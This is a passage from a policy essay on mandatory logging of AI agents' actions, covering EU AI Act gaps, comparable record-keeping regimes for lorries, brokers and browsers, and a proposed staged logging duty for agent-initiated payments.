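Systems already in use by those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An employer could therefore start using a hiring agent in November 2027 and have no duty to keep a log until the agent's design changes significantly. Companies often replace the model an agent runs on, so the exemption's reach will depend largely on whether that counts as a significant change.

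The delay may also make one right hard to use. Since 2 August 2026, someone harmed by a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system has been able to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Mahale notes that for the first sixteen months, the Act doesn't require anyone to have kept the log that could provide an explanation.

Once the logging rules take effect, the European Commission's AI Office will supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and national authorities will supervise most others. The AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records and seal its offices. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

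The AI Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but a company may delete its logs after six months. An investigator who opens a case in the second year could find that the company has lawfully destroyed the evidence. The Act makes companies keep the technical documentation describing an agent for ten years, twenty times as long as they must keep its logs.

### Whether anyone must be able to detect tampering

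The Act doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. Article 12 would let a retailer keep its records in an ordinary database that its administrators can edit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist interference by unauthorised outsiders, but it doesn't stop a company from rewriting its own log.

There is no routine outside check either, since providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. From December 2027, an authority will be able to request the logs, but it will receive the company's copy and have no earlier tree head to compare it with.

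Technical standards could fill the gap. A company that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the Act once the EU has published a reference to that standard in its official journal. Mahale found that the Commission's request to the standards bodies contained only one short instruction on logging to cover everything in Article 12. The request refers back to the Act, which leaves the details to the standard.

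Two draft standards, one international and one European, are well advanced. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), written before either was final, describes how they fit together. The international draft supplies the technical groundwork, and the European draft connects it to the Act.

The international draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, tells each organisation to identify its own requirements for the integrity of its logs. It lists tamper checks only as something that logging "can include". VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, says that an organisation's governance scheme determines who may read, write or delete logs. Outsiders get access only if they have permission and can store the data securely. These rules are sensible for protecting a log from outsiders, but they leave the company in control of it.

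The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, has a clause on log protection. The full draft isn't freely available, so most companies can't yet tell whether that clause will require only a password or something as strong as a Merkle tree. One provision is more promising than the Act itself because, where a system could cause irreversible harm, it requires the company to keep its logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. That could take much longer than six months.

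Other rules are already stricter. The payment card industry's security standard, which Birkholz and colleagues cite in a comparison of logging rules, calls for tamper-proof audit trails and twelve months of records. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that AI standards could require immutable logs with tamper detection for safety-relevant functions. The EU could therefore get verifiable logs without amending the Act if the people drafting the standards require them.

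### American and Chinese rules

| Law or bill | What it requires | Does it require logs of agents' actions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Event logs for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Only for high-risk agents, and it doesn't say which actions |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
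| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House | Audits and transparency reports | Press reports mention no such duty |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network logs, kept for at least six months | Not specifically |

California's law has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the most powerful models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report. A company may well need good logs to write these reports, but neither law requires it to record what its agents do. Both laws also cover only companies that develop frontier models, so the retailer and the bakery have no duties under them.

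Members of Congress have proposed many AI bills, but few have become law. As of September, none of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor. One would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. In July, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports. Another bill would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on their own safety bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse). These proposals all concern the companies that build frontier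 models, and none of the reports mentions a duty to log agents' actions.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs of network activity and security incidents. China's 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content require providers to keep the related logs for six months if they give a user content without a visible label. Either kind of log may include an agent's activity, but neither the law nor the rules require an entry to show which tool the agent called or who approved the call.

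### The recorder in the lorry

Since May 2006, newly registered heavy lorries in the EU have needed a digital tachograph, which logs speed, distance and each driver's hours. It is meant to stop hauliers from keeping tired drivers at the wheel. The device signs the data when someone downloads it, and a chain of certificates links the signature to a root authority run by the European Commission's research centre. If a haulier edits the file afterwards, the signature is no longer valid.

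Drivers cheat by falsifying the data before it reaches the recorder. The best-known trick is to put a magnet beside the sensor on the gearbox. The sensor stops registering movement, so the tachograph produces a validly signed record that the driver was resting, even if the lorry was travelling at 80 kilometres an hour. Some drivers instead use a colleague's card, so that one person's hours appear to be split between two people.

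Regulators responded by adding a second source of evidence. The "smart" tachographs fitted to new lorries since June 2019 use satellite positioning, which a magnet on the gearbox doesn't affect. They also send roadside inspectors a short radio message with warnings about sensor faults and possible tampering, so the inspectors can choose which lorries to stop.

The rule works mainly because a lorry has to use public roads. An officer can pull it over, read the recorder, compare the data with fuel and toll receipts, and keep the vehicle off the road. EU countries must check at least 3% of drivers' working days, with at least 30% of those checks at the roadside and at least half at company premises. Approved workshops also inspect each device every two years. These checks are much less thorough than a browser checking every connection, but a driver who cheats every week has a fair chance of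 being caught eventually.

Most AI agents never encounter an inspector. Payments are the closest they come to an outside check, because the money has to go through a company that keeps its own record.

### Records that brokers may not rewrite

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers brokers' records, including their business messages. In 1997 the SEC allowed brokers to store these electronically, provided that nobody could overwrite or erase them. Since 2023 brokers have been allowed to instead use a system that permits changes, if it keeps an audit trail that shows what changed, when and by whom, and from which an examiner can recreate the original. Brokers must keep most of these records for three or six years.

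The SEC also requires a senior officer of the broker, or an outside firm, to promise in writing to hand over the records on request. An outside firm with its own access is particularly useful when the broker has something to hide.

Keeping stored records from being altered was easier than making sure the records were complete. In 2016 the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping records in a form that somebody could alter. Much larger fines followed when the SEC discovered that bankers were doing business over WhatsApp and personal text messages, which never entered the archive. JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million in December 2021, and the following September the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms. An AI agent's operator could similarly get around a log that nobody can rewrite by running the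 jobs it wants to hide through a second, unlogged agent.

The SEC could enforce the rule because brokers must register with it to do business, and its examiners can visit them. Each message also has a recipient, who may still have a copy. Even so, JPMorgan admitted to record-keeping failures that had gone on for nearly three years.

Both cases suggest placing a logging duty on a business that could lose its licence. The bakery can run an agent without a licence, but the bank or payment company that moves its money needs one and is already accountable to examiners.

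### Who should decide what browsers accept

If payment companies refuse unlogged agents, they will hold a power much like that of browser makers. The EU has already argued at length about the browser makers' power, over Article 45 of eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification.

The argument was about certificates that state a website owner's legal identity and come from government-supervised CAs. In 2019 Chrome and Firefox stopped showing owners' names prominently beside the address, partly because users took little notice of them. In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise the supervised certificates and display the owner's identity. The compromise text of late 2023 also ruled out any mandatory requirements for these certificates beyond those in the law.

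Several hundred security researchers signed an open letter against it that November, and Mozilla campaigned alongside them. They feared that browsers would no longer be able to require Certificate Transparency receipts for the supervised certificates, or drop a supervised CA that had misbehaved. A government could then pressure a CA in its own country to forge a certificate, and every browser in Europe would have to accept it.

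The EU adopted the law in 2024 with some reassurance for critics. Its preamble says that browser makers remain free to decide how to secure domains and encrypt traffic. They may also act against particular certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach. They must then notify the authorities, who will ask them to reverse the action if an investigation leaves the certificate's status intact. Critics thought such broad protection belonged in the binding articles, since a preamble only guides how those articles are interpreted.

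Legislators reasonably complained that a few companies, most of them American, decide which European CAs can sell a working certificate. Nobody elected these companies, and a CA removed from their trusted lists has no regulator to appeal to. The companies also have commercial interests. Google, for example, runs logs that compete with those it judges.

Browser makers could point to their record. They dropped DigiNotar within days, although it was registered with the Dutch telecoms regulator when the intruder broke in. They also acted against unauthorised certificates that came from French and Indian government agencies. Waiting for the supervisor's verdict would have taken longer in all three cases, and in two of them the state itself had caused the problem. Users who dislike a browser's decisions can also install another one.

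The browser makers have the better argument for letting a browser reject a dangerous certificate at once, because a forged certificate does its damage in the first few days. The legislators are more convincing about appeals, especially for payments, since a shop can't replace Visa as easily as a user can replace Chrome. A law could reconcile the two by letting a network refuse immediately, requiring it to give reasons, and giving the operator a quick appeal to a public authority while the refusal stands.

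### A staged duty for agents that pay

The design below starts with payments and borrows from existing logging requirements involving browsers, lorries and brokers. Its thresholds are illustrative, and a legislature would need trial data to set them properly.

The duty covers any payment whose payee, amount or timing an AI agent chooses, unless a person confirms that particular payment. It does not cover a fixed monthly rent transfer. The company that holds the payer's card or account details must log the payments, so the bakery's owner has almost nothing to do.

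A sudden rise in meaningless confirmations would show that the definition is failing. If one employee at the retailer "approves" 300 refunds in ten minutes, the company has found a way around it. Regulators can detect this from the times of the approvals.

**Receipt.** When the flour agent tries to spend €400, the company holding the bakery's card details logs the request and the result, as in the refund example. It releases the payment only once it has a receipt for the request. The log publishes its tree heads and keeps the entry encrypted. Companies must keep the keys and entries for at least five years, so that the evidence lasts as long as the AI Office's power to fine.

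An auditor can test this stage by picking payments at random from the bank's records and asking for the matching log entries. If the auditor picks 3,000 payments and finds an entry for every one, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one payment in 1,000 is missing from the log. A missing entry is a sign of failure, and several missing from one company suggest that it is choosing what to log. The sample has to come from the bank's records because a sample drawn from the log would always look complete.

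Each payment needs receipts from logs run by two independent operators, so that one corrupted disk can't destroy the only copy. Neither operator may belong to the payer, the model company, the card network or the other operator, and the two must use different hosting companies. There should be at least four approved operators before anyone starts refusing payments that lack receipts, so that companies can still choose among three if one fails.

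This stage is failing if one operator signs nearly all the receipts, or if two supposedly separate logs go down in the same outage. A merger between operators can cause the same problem, so approval should lapse when ownership changes.

**Named readers.** The law has to say who reads the log, since few people will volunteer:

- The payer sees its own entries beside the payments on its bank statement.
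- The card network or bank compares its count of agent payments with the log's count every day.
- An accredited auditor, working under access rules like those for the evaluators inside AI companies, reads a random sample in full.
- The financial regulator can demand any entry, and an outside firm holds a spare set of keys in case the company refuses, as under the SEC's rule.

Regulators can test whether people are reading the logs by planting mistakes. Suppose a regulator arranges 100 test payments with faults that a careful reader should notice, such as an amount above the approved limit. If readers report only 40 of them within a month, much of the log is not being read carefully. Regulators should start these tests well before penalties take effect.

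For a year, there are no penalties. Networks check the receipts but let every payment through, and they publish the share of payments that would have passed. A low share in the first months needn't cause alarm, because most certificate authorities also waited until just before Chrome's deadlines to comply.

The government should focus on the share of payments that arrive with receipts but still fail the check. These failures come from companies that tried to comply, so the likely cause is faulty software or unclear rules. If the expected failure rate near the end of the year is much higher than the 0.2% of connections that failed Chrome's rule in 2018, the government should postpone the next stage.

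Payment networks first make whoever sent an unlogged agent bear the loss in a dispute. Six months later, they begin refusing payments without two valid receipts. The rule applies to newly issued agent credentials, and older ones remain valid until they expire. If too few logs are working, networks may let through small payments, for example up to €50 each, with a daily limit per agent. Without the daily limit, a thief could knock the logs offline and then make any number of small payments.

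The danger at this stage is that compliance will look excellent while the rule covers a shrinking share of agents' payments. Owners who dislike the rule can give their agents an ordinary card number, and those payments won't appear in the networks' figures. Regulators would need to survey businesses about how their agents pay, and check a sample of disputed ordinary card payments to see whether an agent placed the order. If businesses report using more agents while the number of logged payments falls, the duty is driving agents out of the logs. Tougher penalties for the owners who still comply would speed that up, so the government would do better to make the logged route cheaper and quicker to use.
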